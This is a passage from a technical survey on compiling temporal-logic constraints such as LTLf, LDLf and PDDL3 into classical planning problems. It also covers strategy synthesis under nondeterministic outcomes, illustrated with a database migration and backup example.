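An LDLf formula can be compiled in the same way once it has been translated into an automaton. De Giacomo and Vardi split path expressions much as until is split. The formula ⟨ρ₁; ρ₂⟩φ becomes ⟨ρ₁⟩⟨ρ₂⟩φ, and ⟨ρ*⟩φ becomes φ ∨ ⟨ρ⟩⟨ρ*⟩φ, so the repetition either stops or runs ρ once more. The resulting formulas are the states of an alternating automaton. An equivalent NFA can be exponentially larger, but a program can build each part only when the search reaches it.

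The fresh-check rule, [true*; did-migrate; (¬did-verify)*; did-delete-old]ff, leads to a small deterministic automaton.

| Automaton state | After migrate | After verify | After delete-old | After any other action | Accepting? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| checked (initial) | unchecked | checked | checked | checked | yes |
| unchecked | unchecked | checked | broken | unchecked | yes |
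| broken | broken | broken | broken | broken | no |

In the planning problem, `migrate` makes `unchecked` true, `verify` makes it false, and `delete-old` breaks the rule if `unchecked` is true. Encoding Ann and Bob's alternating shifts, which LTLf could not express, takes little more than an atom that records whose turn it is.

The experiments that compare these encodings used formulas in LTLf and pure-past LTL, so they don't show how well planners handle LDLf rules. De Giacomo and colleagues think their method could extend to a pure-past version of LDLf, but leave that to future work.

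### The encodings in experiments

Baier and McIlraith compared their compilation with TLPLAN on 64 problems from three domains. They gave the compiled problems to FFX, a heuristic planner that supports derived predicates. FFX solved 60 and TLPLAN 35. On 16 of the 35 problems that both solved, FFX was at least 100 times as fast. They call the results unsurprising, because TLPLAN can discard plans that violate a rule but has nothing to guide it towards something that must still happen. They gave TLPLAN additional handwritten advice, because without this advice TLPLAN ran out of memory on most of the goals.

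In 2023, De Giacomo and colleagues compared the compilations by running LAMA on problems compiled with their own tool, Plan4Past, and with the two older encodings. They allowed 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory per problem. They took some of the rules from Torres and Baier and wrote the others themselves.

| Problems | Number | Plan4Past | Baier and McIlraith | Torres and Baier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
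| Torres and Baier's rules, three domains | 32 | 32 | 20 | 32 |
| New rules, Rovers | 40 | 33 | 22 | 6 |
| New rules, Blocksworld | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| New rules, Openstacks | 30 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| New rules, Elevator | 29 | 29 | 29 | 4 |
| All | 152 | 122 | 80 | 48 |

On Torres and Baier's rules for Blocksworld, a domain about stacking blocks, compilation and search took an average of 1.4 seconds with Plan4Past, 13.1 with Baier and McIlraith's encoding and 20.4 with Torres and Baier's. Plan4Past compiled almost 95 per cent of all the problems within 10 seconds. Baier and McIlraith's translator compiled only 7 of the 21 new Blocksworld problems.

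The totals probably make Plan4Past look somewhat better than it is. Its developers designed the new rules to strain the compilers, and wrote them in pure-past LTL before looking for LTLf equivalents. They also left out one family of Torres and Baier's formulas, with nested untils, because they found no easy translation into pure-past LTL. Anyone whose rules take that form would have to find a translation before using the tool.

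The Openstacks results may matter most to someone with rules like the administrator's. The new rules there require one product before another, which is the same form as the backup rule, and also require every order to be shipped. Baier and McIlraith's encoding solved 8 of these problems, and the newer Plan4Past solved 7.

To isolate the overhead of the pure-past compilation, De Giacomo and colleagues (2022) took 102 Blocksworld and 150 Elevator problems with ordinary goals, rewrote each goal g as "once g", and compared Fast Downward's running times before and after compilation. The times were close, even on the harder problems. They also compared Plan4Past with two tools that construct the DFA explicitly, on the goal of serving up to 20 lift passengers in any order. The DFA for 20 passengers has about a million states, while Plan4Past stores 20 atoms. The other two tools reached the five-minute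 limit with far fewer passengers.

### Why a smaller encoding can be slower

Of the LTLf methods in the 2023 comparison, Torres and Baier's encoding has the best worst-case size but solved the fewest problems, because it adds so many bookkeeping actions to the plans. On Torres and Baier's own rules, these made up an average of 94 per cent of the actions in the compiled plans. In Openstacks with the new rules, plans with 24 real actions grew to 841 actions in all, and LAMA examined about 1.2 million states per problem to find them, compared with about 100 for Plan4Past. A planner's work can grow exponentially with the length of the plan, so a compact problem description does not make up for plans that are 35 times as long.

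Baier and McIlraith's encoding adds no bookkeeping actions, and LAMA examined about as many states with it as with Plan4Past. In Elevator, both averaged about 1.7 million states and roughly 230 seconds. In other domains, the difference came mostly from compilation time. Once a small automaton has been built, there is little reason to expect the pure-past encoding to perform better.

How an encoding stores its information also affects performance. De Giacomo and colleagues tried a version of Plan4Past without derived predicates, in which every action directly updates the truth of every subformula through conditional effects. This version represented the same rules but performed much worse.

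Two equally small rules can also affect a heuristic very differently. A common heuristic estimates the distance to the goal by ignoring everything that actions make false. In the compiled backup problem, "not broken" is true at the start and so stays true in this estimate. The estimate for the initial state is therefore two actions, migrate and delete-old, as if the rule did not exist. The planner abandons the branch that starts with migrate only after trying it and finding that no action can restore "not broken". With "notified at some point", the goal contains an atom that is false at the start, so the initial estimate includes notify.

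## Compiling PDDL3 constraints without automata

The automaton encodings let a planner migrate too early and only then find that it can't reach the goal. PDDL3's `always`, `sometime`, `at-most-once`, `sometime-before` and `sometime-after` allow a simpler compilation that forbids the offending action. This requires the compiler to use regression, which means working out before an action happens whether a condition will be true after it.

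### Regression

Rintanen, in *Regression for Classical and Nondeterministic Planning*, defines regression for ground PDDL actions, meaning actions whose parameters already stand for particular objects. To regress a formula φ through an action a, replace every atom f in φ with

Γ_f(a) ∨ (f ∧ ¬Γ_¬f(a)).

Γ_f(a) is the condition under which a makes f true, and Γ_¬f(a) is the condition under which a makes f false. Each condition is "true" if the effect is unconditional and "false" if a doesn't have that effect. The replacement therefore means that f is true after a if a makes it true, or if f was already true and a doesn't make it false.

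The result, R(φ, a), is true before the action exactly when φ is true after it. Here are some regressions from the running example.

| Condition wanted afterwards | Action | Condition needed beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| migrated | migrate | true |
| verified | migrate | false |
| backed-up | migrate | backed-up |
| old-deleted → verified | delete-old | verified |
| old-deleted → verified | migrate | ¬old-deleted |

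If the backup command worked only when the disk had room, regressing backed-up through it would give "disk-has-room or backed-up".

### What TCORE adds for each constraint

Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues (2021) present TCORE, a compiler that uses regression, in *On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away*. TCORE builds on Percassi and Gerevini's compilation of soft rules, which has to let a plan break a rule and record the penalty. Because TCORE handles hard rules, it can block any action that would break one.

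TCORE makes the additions below for every action a and every constraint. Each constraint that needs a monitoring atom (*seen* or *hold*) gets its own.

| Constraint | New precondition of a | New effects of a | New goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `(always φ)` | R(φ, a) | – | – |
| `(at-most-once φ)` | not (seen-φ ∧ ¬φ ∧ R(φ, a)) | if R(φ, a), seen-φ becomes true | – |
| `(sometime-before φ ψ)` | R(φ, a) → seen-ψ | if R(ψ, a), seen-ψ becomes true | – |
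| `(sometime φ)` | – | if R(φ, a), hold becomes true | hold |
| `(sometime-after φ ψ)` | – | if R(ψ, a), hold becomes true; if R(φ, a) ∧ ¬R(ψ, a), hold becomes false | hold |

An `always` constraint needs no memory, because the current state and the action determine whether the next state violates it. For `at-most-once`, the precondition blocks an action if φ was true earlier, is false now and the action would make it true again. Under `(at-most-once (maintenance-mode))`, for instance, the planner can apply the action that switches maintenance mode on only if the mode has never been on or is already on.

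The precondition for `sometime-before` checks the value seen-ψ has before the action, so it blocks an action that makes φ and ψ true together for the first time, as PDDL3's strict definition requires.

TCORE also accounts for the initial state by setting seen-φ or seen-ψ to true if its formula is true there. The hold atom of a `sometime-after` constraint starts true unless φ is true and ψ is false in that state.

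### The administrator's rules after compilation

For `(sometime-before (migrated) (backed-up))`, TCORE changes two actions:

```
(:action backup
  :effect (and (backed-up) (seen-backed-up)))

(:action migrate
  :precondition (seen-backed-up)
  :effect (and (migrated) (not (verified))))
```

The other three actions stay as they were. Regressing migrated through verify, for example, gives back migrated, so verify can't cause a violation. The precondition "if migrated, then seen-backed-up", which verify should in principle get, is redundant. It holds in every state the planner can reach, because migrate is the only action that makes migrated true and it already requires seen-backed-up. TCORE leaves out such additions whenever regression returns the formula unchanged.

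The plan "migrate, backup, delete-old" now fails at its first step. The compiled problem has 12 reachable states, the same as the non-violating states in the automaton encoding, but the planner never generates the violating ones. The heuristic that ignores everything actions make false also gives a better estimate for the initial state, three actions instead of two, because migrate needs an atom that only backup supplies.

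In this domain, seen-backed-up always has the same value as backed-up because no action destroys a backup. The monitoring atom matters for the verification rule, `(sometime-before (old-deleted) (verified))`. Verify sets seen-verified, and delete-old requires it. A second migration clears verified but leaves seen-verified true, so the compiled problem still allows deletion after a stale check. This is correct because the rule as written also allows it.

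The stricter `(always (imply (old-deleted) (verified)))` compiles into two preconditions, shown in the last two rows of the regression table. Delete-old requires verified, and migrate requires that the old copy still exists. The administrator could have written both by hand but might easily have forgotten the one on migrate.

Suppose users must also receive a notice at the time of a migration or afterwards. The hold atom starts true, migrate makes it false if nobody has sent a notice, and notify makes it true. Every action remains applicable, but the goal now includes hold, so the planner has to add notify.

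### Why grounding makes this costly

To test TCORE, Bonassi and colleagues took problems with preferences from the 2006 competition, ran planners on them, and turned the preferences that each resulting plan satisfied into hard constraints, so every problem had at least one solution. LAMA solved 311 of the 416 problems with TCORE's output, 235 with Baier and McIlraith's automata, and 19 with Torres and Baier's encoding. Among planners that read the constraints directly, OPTIC solved 228, MIPS-XXL 143, and SGPlan, the 2006 winner, 50.

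TCORE did worse than Baier and McIlraith's method in one domain, the purchasing domain TPP, where TCORE solved 22 of 98 problems and their method solved 58. On several of these problems, TCORE never finished grounding, the step that replaces each action with one copy for every combination of objects its parameters can take.

If the administrator has 100 databases and 20 servers, and migrate takes a database, a source and a destination, grounding produces up to 100 × 20 × 20 = 40,000 migrate actions. A fourth parameter with ten possible values would raise this to 400,000. TCORE has to regress the formulas in every constraint through each of these actions, although most of the regressions leave the formulas unchanged.

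*Lifted Successor Generation in Numeric Planning* (2025) notes that grounding often works well on existing benchmarks but can make a problem exponentially larger. In *When both Grounding and not Grounding are Bad*, Filipe and Behnke (2026) partially ground the facts and leave the actions ungrounded in planners that translate problems into propositional logic. On problems that are hard to ground, their best version outperformed earlier methods at finding the shortest plan.

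### LiftedTCORE: regression with the parameters left open

Mantenoglou and colleagues' LiftedTCORE compiles constraints without grounding. It makes the same additions as TCORE, but regresses formulas through actions whose parameters are still variables.

Take the backup rule for a single database called payroll. The action migrate makes `(migrated ?d)` true, which concerns payroll only if ?d is payroll. LiftedTCORE therefore regresses `(migrated payroll)` to

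`(or (= ?d payroll) (migrated payroll))`

and adds one precondition to migrate:

```
(imply (or (= ?d payroll) (migrated payroll))
       (seen-backed-up-payroll))
```

This covers all 40,000 ground versions of the action at once.

Effects that apply to many objects need different treatment. Suppose an action has the effect that every database ?x on a server ?s becomes migrated. The variable ?x has no meaning outside that effect, so a precondition can't compare it with payroll. LiftedTCORE instead substitutes payroll for ?x, and the regression becomes "payroll is on ?s, or payroll has already been migrated".

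Anyone who reimplements LiftedTCORE should follow the paper's algorithm rather than its prose, which gives the wrong monitoring atom for `sometime-before`. With that atom, every migration would require an earlier migration, so no migration could ever happen.

### LCC: checking one step late

The other method, the Lifted Constraint Compiler (LCC), does without regression. It gives every action the same extra preconditions and effects, all of which refer to the state before the action. For the backup rule these are:

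- precondition: if migrated is true, seen-backed-up must be true
- effect: if backed-up is true, seen-backed-up becomes true

An action can therefore break the rule, but no action can follow it.

| Plan so far | Facts | seen-backed-up | Can another action follow? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| migrate | {migrated} | no | no |
| backup | {backed-up} | no | yes |
| backup, migrate | {backed-up, migrated} | yes | yes |

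The delay would leave the last state of a plan unchecked. If `migrated` were the only goal, the plan `migrate` would reach it before any precondition could expose the violation. LCC therefore adds an action, `fin`, with the same extra preconditions, and requires every plan to end with it. After `migrate`, `fin` can't be applied either, so the plan fails.

`at-most-once` needs another monitoring atom because LCC can't detect in advance that φ will become true a second time. This atom becomes true once φ has been true and then false, and no action can happen while both the atom and φ are true.

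LCC's compilation time grows linearly with the number of actions plus the number of constraints, if attaching the whole shared set of conditions to an action counts as one operation. Writing the conditions out in full for each action takes space proportional to the number of actions times the number of constraints.

### What the theorems guarantee

Bonassi and colleagues prove that the problem compiled by TCORE has a solution exactly when the original does. Mantenoglou and colleagues prove stronger results for their own compilers, LiftedTCORE and LCC. With LiftedTCORE, a plan is valid for the original problem if and only if it is valid for the compiled one. With LCC, a plan is valid for the original problem if and only if the plan followed by fin is valid for the compiled one, and every valid compiled plan ends with fin.

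The proofs rely on the added effects changing only monitoring atoms. A plan therefore passes through the same original facts in both problems, and its validity can differ between them only because of an added precondition or goal. In the backup rule, LiftedTCORE's precondition on migrate fails exactly when migrating would break the rule, that is, when no state so far has contained a backup. The proofs make the same comparison for each of the other constraint types.

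These results hold for the five operators above, without numbers or deadlines, when each action has one outcome and actions happen one at a time. Bonassi and colleagues also assume that no action makes the same atom true and false at once. Mantenoglou and colleagues don't need this assumption, because in their definition the atom ends up true. The theorems are about the algorithms, so a bug in the software could still produce a wrong compilation.

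### The comparison on 280 problems

Mantenoglou and colleagues generated 280 problems from the seven domains of the 2023 planning competition, half with constraints on particular objects and half with quantified constraints. The generator found an optimal plan for a problem without constraints, then searched for a constraint that would force a longer plan. In a sliding-robot puzzle, for example, forbidding one robot to enter one square raised the shortest solution from two moves to four.

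LAMA had 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory for each compiled problem and stopped at the first plan it found. LTL-C is Baier and McIlraith's automaton-based compiler.

| Problems solved | LCC | TCORE | LiftedTCORE | LTL-C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constraints on particular objects (140) | 133 | 132 | 133 | 91 |
| Constraints with quantifiers (140) | 113 | 113 | 105 | 67 |
| All (280) | 246 | 245 | 238 | 158 |

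LTL-C could not run on two domains because it doesn't support effects that apply to all objects of a kind. On the 200 problems from the other five, LCC and TCORE each solved 173, LiftedTCORE 165 and LTL-C 158, so the gap is much smaller there than in the totals.

The compiled problems differed enormously in size.

| Average per problem | LiftedTCORE | LCC | TCORE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions | 7 | 8 | about 21,000 |
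| Effects, particular objects | 58 | 63 | about 95,000 |
| Effects, quantifiers | 60 | 67 | about 96,000 |
| Compilation time, particular objects | 0.023 s | 0.003 s | 4.5 s |
| Compilation time, quantifiers | 0.081 s | 0.003 s | 6.0 s |

TCORE's largest output had 411,000 actions and 1.8 million effects. A person can check how a rule was compiled by reading eight actions, but not 21,000. The lifted compilers' smaller output hardly helped LAMA solve more problems, though, because LAMA then does the grounding that they skipped. Planners that don't ground could benefit more, but Mantenoglou and colleagues note that these still have limited support for the complex preconditions and conditional effects that the compilers produce.

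LCC's delay usually made the search longer. On problems that LAMA solved with all three of the newer compilers, it examined fewer states on average with LiftedTCORE than with LCC in ten of the fourteen sets. The relative gap was widest in a quantum-circuit domain with quantified constraints, where LAMA averaged 224 states with LiftedTCORE and about 408,000 with LCC. LCC did better in a labyrinth domain with constraints on particular objects, averaging 770 states against 1,453 with LiftedTCORE.

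LiftedTCORE also led to faster planning than LCC on 161 of the 234 problems solved with both. But with quantified constraints, the largest formula it added had 26 atoms on average, compared with 18 for LCC, and the larger formulas slowed LAMA down.

### When there are hundreds of constraints

The 280 problems had very few constraints. Mantenoglou and colleagues' count of constraint types adds up to 20 for each set of 20 problems, or one per problem. They also ran the compilers on four of the five domains from the 2021 TCORE experiment, where a problem can have hundreds of constraints. TCORE solved 227 problems, LTL-C 161, LCC 49 and LiftedTCORE 39. Software incompatibilities kept the two lifted compilers, LCC and LiftedTCORE, from running on one domain. Excluding that domain, TCORE still solved 194 problems, compared with 49 for LCC and 39 for LiftedTCORE.

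For example, with one backup rule for each of the administrator's 100 databases, LiftedTCORE adds 100 preconditions to migrate, since the action could apply to any database. When LAMA grounds the problem, each of the 40,000 migrate actions gets all 100, for a total of four million. TCORE grounds first and adds only one precondition to each action, since migrating payroll, for instance, affects only the payroll rule. In the experiment, LAMA often ran out of memory on the lifted compilers' output before it began to search.

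### Choosing a compiler

An author can estimate the number of ground actions by multiplying together, for each action, the number of objects each parameter can stand for, then adding up the results. TCORE handled an average of 21,000 ground actions in about five seconds, so it is the safest choice for problems up to roughly that size, however many rules there are. The five actions in the administrator's original problem have no parameters, so they need no grounding.

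The lifted compilers make more sense when there are many objects, actions that take several parameters, and only a few rules. LiftedTCORE is the better choice when the rules name particular objects, and LCC when they contain quantifiers. But if the planner grounds the problem anyway, it may fail where TCORE would have failed.

Problems that combine many objects with many rules are the hardest. In the later experiment, LTL-C solved 58 TPP problems, TCORE 24, LCC 8 and LiftedTCORE none. Mantenoglou and colleagues attribute LTL-C's relative success to its derived predicates, which break large formulas into smaller ones.

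None of the three newer compilers suits a robot planner that creates objects, such as grasps and paths, during planning. Zaman and Neary explain that TCORE needs the full list of objects in advance, LiftedTCORE's equality checks don't work in such planners, and LCC's extra action disrupts the planners' alternation between planning and sampling. Zaman and Neary's own compiler combines automata with regression. Every plan starts with a "valid" token that the goal requires. An action that irreparably breaks a rule deletes the token, and no action can restore it, so the planner can drop that branch before computing movements.

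For a rule as uniform as "back up each database before migrating it", the administrator can also write the compact version by hand. The backup action makes `(seen-backed-up ?d)` true, and the migrate action requires it for the same `?d`. This adds only one precondition, however many databases there are, but the compilers' correctness proofs don't cover the handwritten version, so the administrator has to check it separately.

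## Synthesising strategies when action outcomes are uncertain

The compilers described so far assume that every action has exactly one outcome, but a migration can fail halfway and leave a corrupted database. If the model includes both success and failure, the administrator needs a strategy rather than a fixed sequence of actions, because the right next step may depend on how the previous one went.

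This variant of the administrator's problem has four atoms, attempted, migrated, corrupted and backed-up, all false at the start.

| Action | Precondition | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| backup | not corrupted | makes backed-up true |
| migrate | neither migrated nor corrupted | makes attempted true, and also makes either migrated or corrupted true |
| restore | corrupted and backed-up | makes corrupted false |

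The objective is to end with `attempted` true and `corrupted` false. The administrator has to try the migration and leave the database intact, whether or not it has moved.

### Strong solutions

In fully observable nondeterministic (FOND) planning, an action may have several possible outcomes, and the agent sees which one occurred. The model does not specify their probabilities.

De Giacomo and Rubin's *Automata-Theoretic Foundations of FOND Planning for LTLf and LDLf Goals* defines a strategy as a function from the states seen so far to an applicable action, or to nothing, in which case the agent stops. One strategy can generate many traces, depending on the outcomes of its actions. A strategy is a strong solution if every trace it can generate is finite and satisfies the goal, which may be any LTLf or LDLf formula.

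"Migrate, then stop" is not a strong solution. One of its two traces ends in {attempted, corrupted}, where the administrator is stuck because backup and migrate need an uncorrupted database, and restore needs a backup. "Back up, migrate, and restore if the database is corrupted" is a strong solution, and it never takes more than three actions.

### Computing the winning region

An algorithm can find this strategy by working backwards from the goal. It computes the winning region, the set of states from which some strategy still guarantees the objective:

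Win₀ = the states that satisfy the goal

Winᵢ₊₁ = Winᵢ ∪ {s : some action applicable in s has all its outcomes in Winᵢ}

The computation stops when a round adds nothing. Seven states are reachable in the example.

| State | Round in which it enters | What the strategy does there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {attempted, migrated} | 0 | stop |
| {attempted, migrated, backed-up} | 0 | stop |
| {attempted, backed-up} | 0 | stop |
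| {attempted, corrupted, backed-up} | 1 | restore |
| {backed-up} | 2 | migrate |
| ∅ | 3 | backup |
| {attempted, corrupted} | never | – |

The algorithm adds {backed-up} to the winning set only in round 2, because migrate can corrupt the database and round 1 is needed to establish that the backup makes this repairable. It adds the initial state in round 3 through backup. It can't add the initial state through migrate, since one possible outcome is the state from which no strategy wins. Every winning strategy must therefore make a backup before migrating, even though no rule in this problem mentions backups.

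A state's round number is also the largest number of actions that the strategy may still need from that state. To extract a strategy, the program picks, for each state, an action whose outcomes all entered the winning region in earlier rounds. Staying inside the region isn't enough, because an agent in {backed-up} could keep making backups forever and never attempt the migration.

The definition needs the word "applicable". Migrate is not applicable in {attempted, corrupted}, so it has no outcomes there, and "all its outcomes are winning" is vacuously true. A program that skips the applicability check would label this dead end a winning state, and the resulting strategy would have the administrator migrate at once. De Giacomo and Rubin include the condition when they describe the game but omit it from the formula for this step, so anyone who implements the formula has to add it.

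### Rules that depend on the history

The objective so far concerns only the last state, so the strategy needs to know only the current one. Suppose instead that the administrator may give up only after two attempts:

F(Last ∧ ¬corrupted) ∧ (F migrated ∨ F(did-migrate ∧ X F did-migrate))

The domain is in the state {attempted, backed-up} both after one failed attempt and a restore and after two failed attempts and two restores. The strategy should migrate in the first case and stop in the second, so it cannot be a function of the current state alone.

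As in the compilations, the remedy is to pair each domain state with an automaton state, here from a DFA for the formula. Win₀ then contains the pairs whose automaton state is accepting, and the rest of the computation stays the same. The automaton state serves as the strategy's memory, which in this example records the number of attempts so far. The resulting strategy takes at most five actions: backup, migrate, restore, migrate, restore.

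Planning teams can use existing FOND planners and their heuristics for this. Fuggitti's compilation produces an ordinary FOND problem, and De Giacomo and Rubin point out that the game on the pairs is also a FOND problem, with a goal that concerns only the last state.

### Synthesis as a game

The general form of synthesis takes only a formula, with no separate domain. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces*, divide the atoms between two players, an agent and an environment. In each round both players set their atoms, and the agent may base its choice on everything the environment has done so far. The agent wins if it can stop after finitely many rounds with a trace that satisfies the formula. The formula is realisable if the agent has a strategy that wins whatever the environment does. To find such a strategy, a program translates the formula into an NFA, converts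 the NFA into a DFA and computes the winning region.

Whether a specification is realisable can depend on the order of moves within a round. "The alarm sounds exactly when there is a leak" is realisable only if the agent sees whether there is a leak before it sets the alarm. In planning, the agent moves first, because it picks an action before it knows the outcome.

Planning becomes a special case of synthesis if the agent controls the action atoms and the environment controls the facts. De Giacomo and Vardi write the whole problem as a conjunction of the initial state, the domain's laws, the constraints and the goal. Read literally, this formula makes the agent lose every planning problem, because the environment can make the conjunction false by starting in the wrong state. The parts that describe the environment have to go in front of an implication, so that the agent must achieve the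 goal only if the world behaves as the model describes. Playing directly in the domain avoids the problem, because the environment can then choose only among the listed outcomes.

### Why the worst case is doubly exponential

De Giacomo and Vardi prove that LTLf and LDLf synthesis are 2EXPTIME-complete. Their algorithm takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and no algorithm can do essentially better in the worst case. Both exponentials come from building the DFA. Solving the game is fast by comparison, taking time linear in the number of states.

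For planning, this single figure is misleading, because domains tend to be large and rules short. De Giacomo and Rubin separate the two costs.

| What grows | Complexity of FOND planning | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the domain | EXPTIME-complete | n atoms allow 2ⁿ states |
| the LTLf or LDLf goal | 2EXPTIME-complete | the DFA can be doubly exponential in the formula |

Adding one atom to the domain at most doubles the number of states, but making the formula slightly longer can square the size of the DFA, as adding the sixth configuration switch did in the earlier example.

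Part of the computational complexity does not come from temporal rules. De Giacomo and colleagues point out that with deterministic actions, planning is PSPACE-complete for both LTLf and ordinary goals, and that with uncertain outcomes, planning even for ordinary goals is EXPTIME-complete in the domain.

No algorithm can avoid the second exponential entirely, because some goals need a strategy with that much memory. De Giacomo and Rubin describe a domain in which the environment writes out a long string of zeros, ones and separators and eventually stops. The agent must then declare whether the last word of n digits occurred earlier in the string. As with the configuration switches, the strategy has to record which of the 2ⁿ possible words have occurred, and there are 2^(2ⁿ) such sets. The length of the formula for this goal is only quadratic in n.

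An administrator is unlikely to write such a rule. De Giacomo and Rubin note that the patterns used in business process modelling give very small deterministic automata, and that making an automaton deterministic often doesn't enlarge it much. A goal about the last state adds only polynomial overhead. Rules in pure-past LTL avoid one of the two exponentials.

### Retrying until it works

Suppose the administrator requires the database to move and writes the objective F migrated. The algorithm starts from the two states that contain migrated and adds no others, because every other state can reach them only through migrate, which may corrupt the database instead. The initial state is therefore outside the winning region, so no strong solution exists.

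The agent can still make a backup, migrate, restore the backup after each failure and try again. This strategy fails only if every attempt fails. It is a strong cyclic solution, meaning that from every state it can reach, it can still get to the goal if the outcomes are favourable. For simple goals like this one, a strategy is a strong cyclic solution exactly when it reaches the goal on every fair trace. A trace is fair if, whenever the agent takes the same action in the same state infinitely often, each possible outcome also occurs infinitely often.

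Finding one takes two nested computations:

1. Allow all the states at first.
2. Working back from the goal, collect each state that has an action with every outcome allowed and at least one outcome already collected.
3. Disallow the states that step 2 did not collect, and repeat step 2 until no more states drop out.

The first pass removes only {attempted, corrupted}. The initial state stays because migrate might succeed immediately. In the second pass, migrate no longer qualifies in the initial state because one of its outcomes is now disallowed, but backup does. No more states drop out, and the strategy again begins with a backup. The running time grows with the square of the number of states, whereas finding a strong solution took only linear time.

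De Giacomo and Rubin connect fairness to probability. If each outcome has a fixed positive probability, a strong cyclic solution succeeds with probability 1, whatever those probabilities are. If 30 per cent of attempts fail independently, the chance of five failures in a row is about 1 in 400, and longer runs are even less likely. But if the tool fails because it can't read one table's name, every attempt will fail, and the administrator will migrate and restore forever. The planner can't distinguish these cases. Limiting the number of attempts, as in the two-attempt rule, allows a strong solution, but that solution no longer guarantees the migration.

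De Giacomo and Rubin state that the link between fairness and probability holds for all LTLf and LDLf goals, but it fails for some. Suppose a test server runs drills that either pass or fail, and resets itself after each one. The goal is two passes in a row. With random outcomes, repeated drills achieve this with probability 1. A server that alternates between pass and fail also satisfies the definition of fairness, because both outcomes keep recurring, but it never passes twice in a row. Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2018) note in *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* that the random and logical notions of fairness agree for goals of reaching a state but differ for more general temporal goals. De Giacomo and Rubin's algorithm applies fairness to pairs of domain state and automaton state, so for temporal goals its answer is the one for random outcomes.

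### What a strategy may assume about its environment

Fairness and the domain's list of outcomes are both assumptions about the environment. A domain author may want to add others, such as "the mail server comes back eventually". According to Aminof and colleagues, a formula can serve as an assumption only if the environment can make it true whatever the agent does.

The reason is that an agent can exploit an assumption that fails this test. Suppose the administrator believes that somebody always makes a backup before a migration, and writes this down as a fact about the world:

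(¬attempted W backed-up) → F(Last ∧ attempted ∧ ¬corrupted)

A synthesis program may return the strategy "migrate at once". Attempted becomes true before any backup exists, so the assumption is false and the strategy satisfies the implication, even if the database is corrupted beyond repair. Under Aminof and colleagues' test, the assumption is inadmissible because the environment cannot stop the agent from migrating early. It is a rule for the agent, so it belongs on the other side of the implication.

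For admissible assumptions, Aminof and colleagues require a strategy to achieve the goal against every environment that is certain to keep the assumption. This is a weaker requirement than making the implication true. Suppose the environment first decides whether to raise an alarm, and the agent then decides whether to answer. The assumption is "if there is an alarm, the agent answers", and the goal is "if there is an alarm, the agent doesn't answer". Only an environment that raises no alarm is certain to keep the assumption, and every agent strategy achieves the goal against it. Yet an agent that answers alarms would make the implication false if there were one. Aminof and colleagues prove that any strategy for the implication also meets their definition, and that a solution of one kind exists exactly when a solution of the other kind does. A program can therefore solve the implication,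 provided somebody has first checked that the assumption is admissible. That check is 2EXPTIME-complete for assumptions in LTL, the version of the logic for infinite traces.

Finite traces open another loophole because the agent decides when to stop. For example, the assumption might be "the mail server eventually comes back" and the goal "users receive a notice". If the program evaluates both on the finite trace, the agent can stop while the server is still down, which makes the assumption false and lets the agent win without sending anything. *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018) closes the loophole by evaluating the assumption on the infinite trace, which continues after the agent stops, and the goal on the finite part.

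*LTLf Synthesis Under Environment Specifications for Reachability and Safety Properties* (2023) distinguishes assumptions that must hold at every point so far, such as "an intact backup stays intact", from those that must come true at some point, such as the one about the mail server. It gives an algorithm for tasks and assumptions that combine both kinds. Adding environment assumptions written in LTLf does not raise the worst-case complexity of LTLf synthesis, which is still 2EXPTIME-complete according to *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (2023).

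None of this catches an assumption that is well formed but false. For example, "Migrations never corrupt the database" passes the test because the environment could behave that way, and the resulting strategy migrates without a backup.

### When no strategy can guarantee the objective

If the agent can't guarantee the whole formula, ordinary synthesis returns "unrealisable" and no strategy. That is the safe result for a hard rule, but the administrator often still has a task to complete.

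Best-effort synthesis looks for a strategy that no other strategy dominates. One strategy dominates another if it achieves the goal in every environment in which the other does, and in at least one more. A best-effort strategy guarantees the goal whenever any strategy can, and otherwise still achieves it in some environments if that is possible.

This standard is weaker for safety than it sounds. For the earlier goal F migrated, migrating at once is a best-effort strategy, even though one bad outcome leaves the administrator with a corrupted database and no backup. In an environment where a first migration succeeds but every migration after a backup fails, migrating at once achieves the goal and backing up first doesn't. Such an environment is far-fetched, but because it is possible, no strategy that starts with a backup can dominate migrating at once. Adding "and the database ends up intact"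 to the objective doesn't change this, because the combined objective is still unrealisable and migrating at once might still achieve it. Adding the backup rule does help, because migrating at once is then certain to fail.

Another approach is to keep the objectives separate and guarantee as many as possible. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (Cao, Schewe and colleagues, 2026) gives each objective a value and defines three versions of the problem. If the administrator lists "end attempted and not corrupted" and "eventually migrated" as two objectives, the max-guarantee version can guarantee only the first, so it returns the strategy with the backup.

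Cao and colleagues illustrate the differences with a robot that should visit five rooms of equal value. One path always leads to Room 1. On the other path, a switch that the robot doesn't control sends it either towards Rooms 2 and 3 or towards Rooms 4 and 5.

- Max-guarantee synthesis chooses Room 1, the only room that the robot can promise in advance.
- Max-observation synthesis maximises the number of rooms the robot is sure to have visited by the end, whichever they are. It chooses the path with the switch, for two rooms.
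- Incremental max-observation synthesis recalculates this after every step. Once in Room 2, the robot may find a route to Rooms 4 and 5, which would make three in all. The plain version is free to ignore it, because two was all it could ensure from the start.

Max-observation synthesis treats objectives as interchangeable, so it has the same weakness as weighted preferences in PDDL3: it will break one safety rule to satisfy two conveniences that are each valued the same as that rule. Cao and colleagues describe a combined approach that guarantees a fixed set of objectives and then maximises the rest. Safety rules belong in the fixed set.

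Under the paper's definitions, a trace satisfies an objective if any initial stretch of it does. A safety rule such as "never corrupted" is therefore satisfied by the first state alone, whatever comes later. The paper's algorithm is stricter and requires the guaranteed objectives to hold at the same moment, which an agent needs if it stops at that moment.

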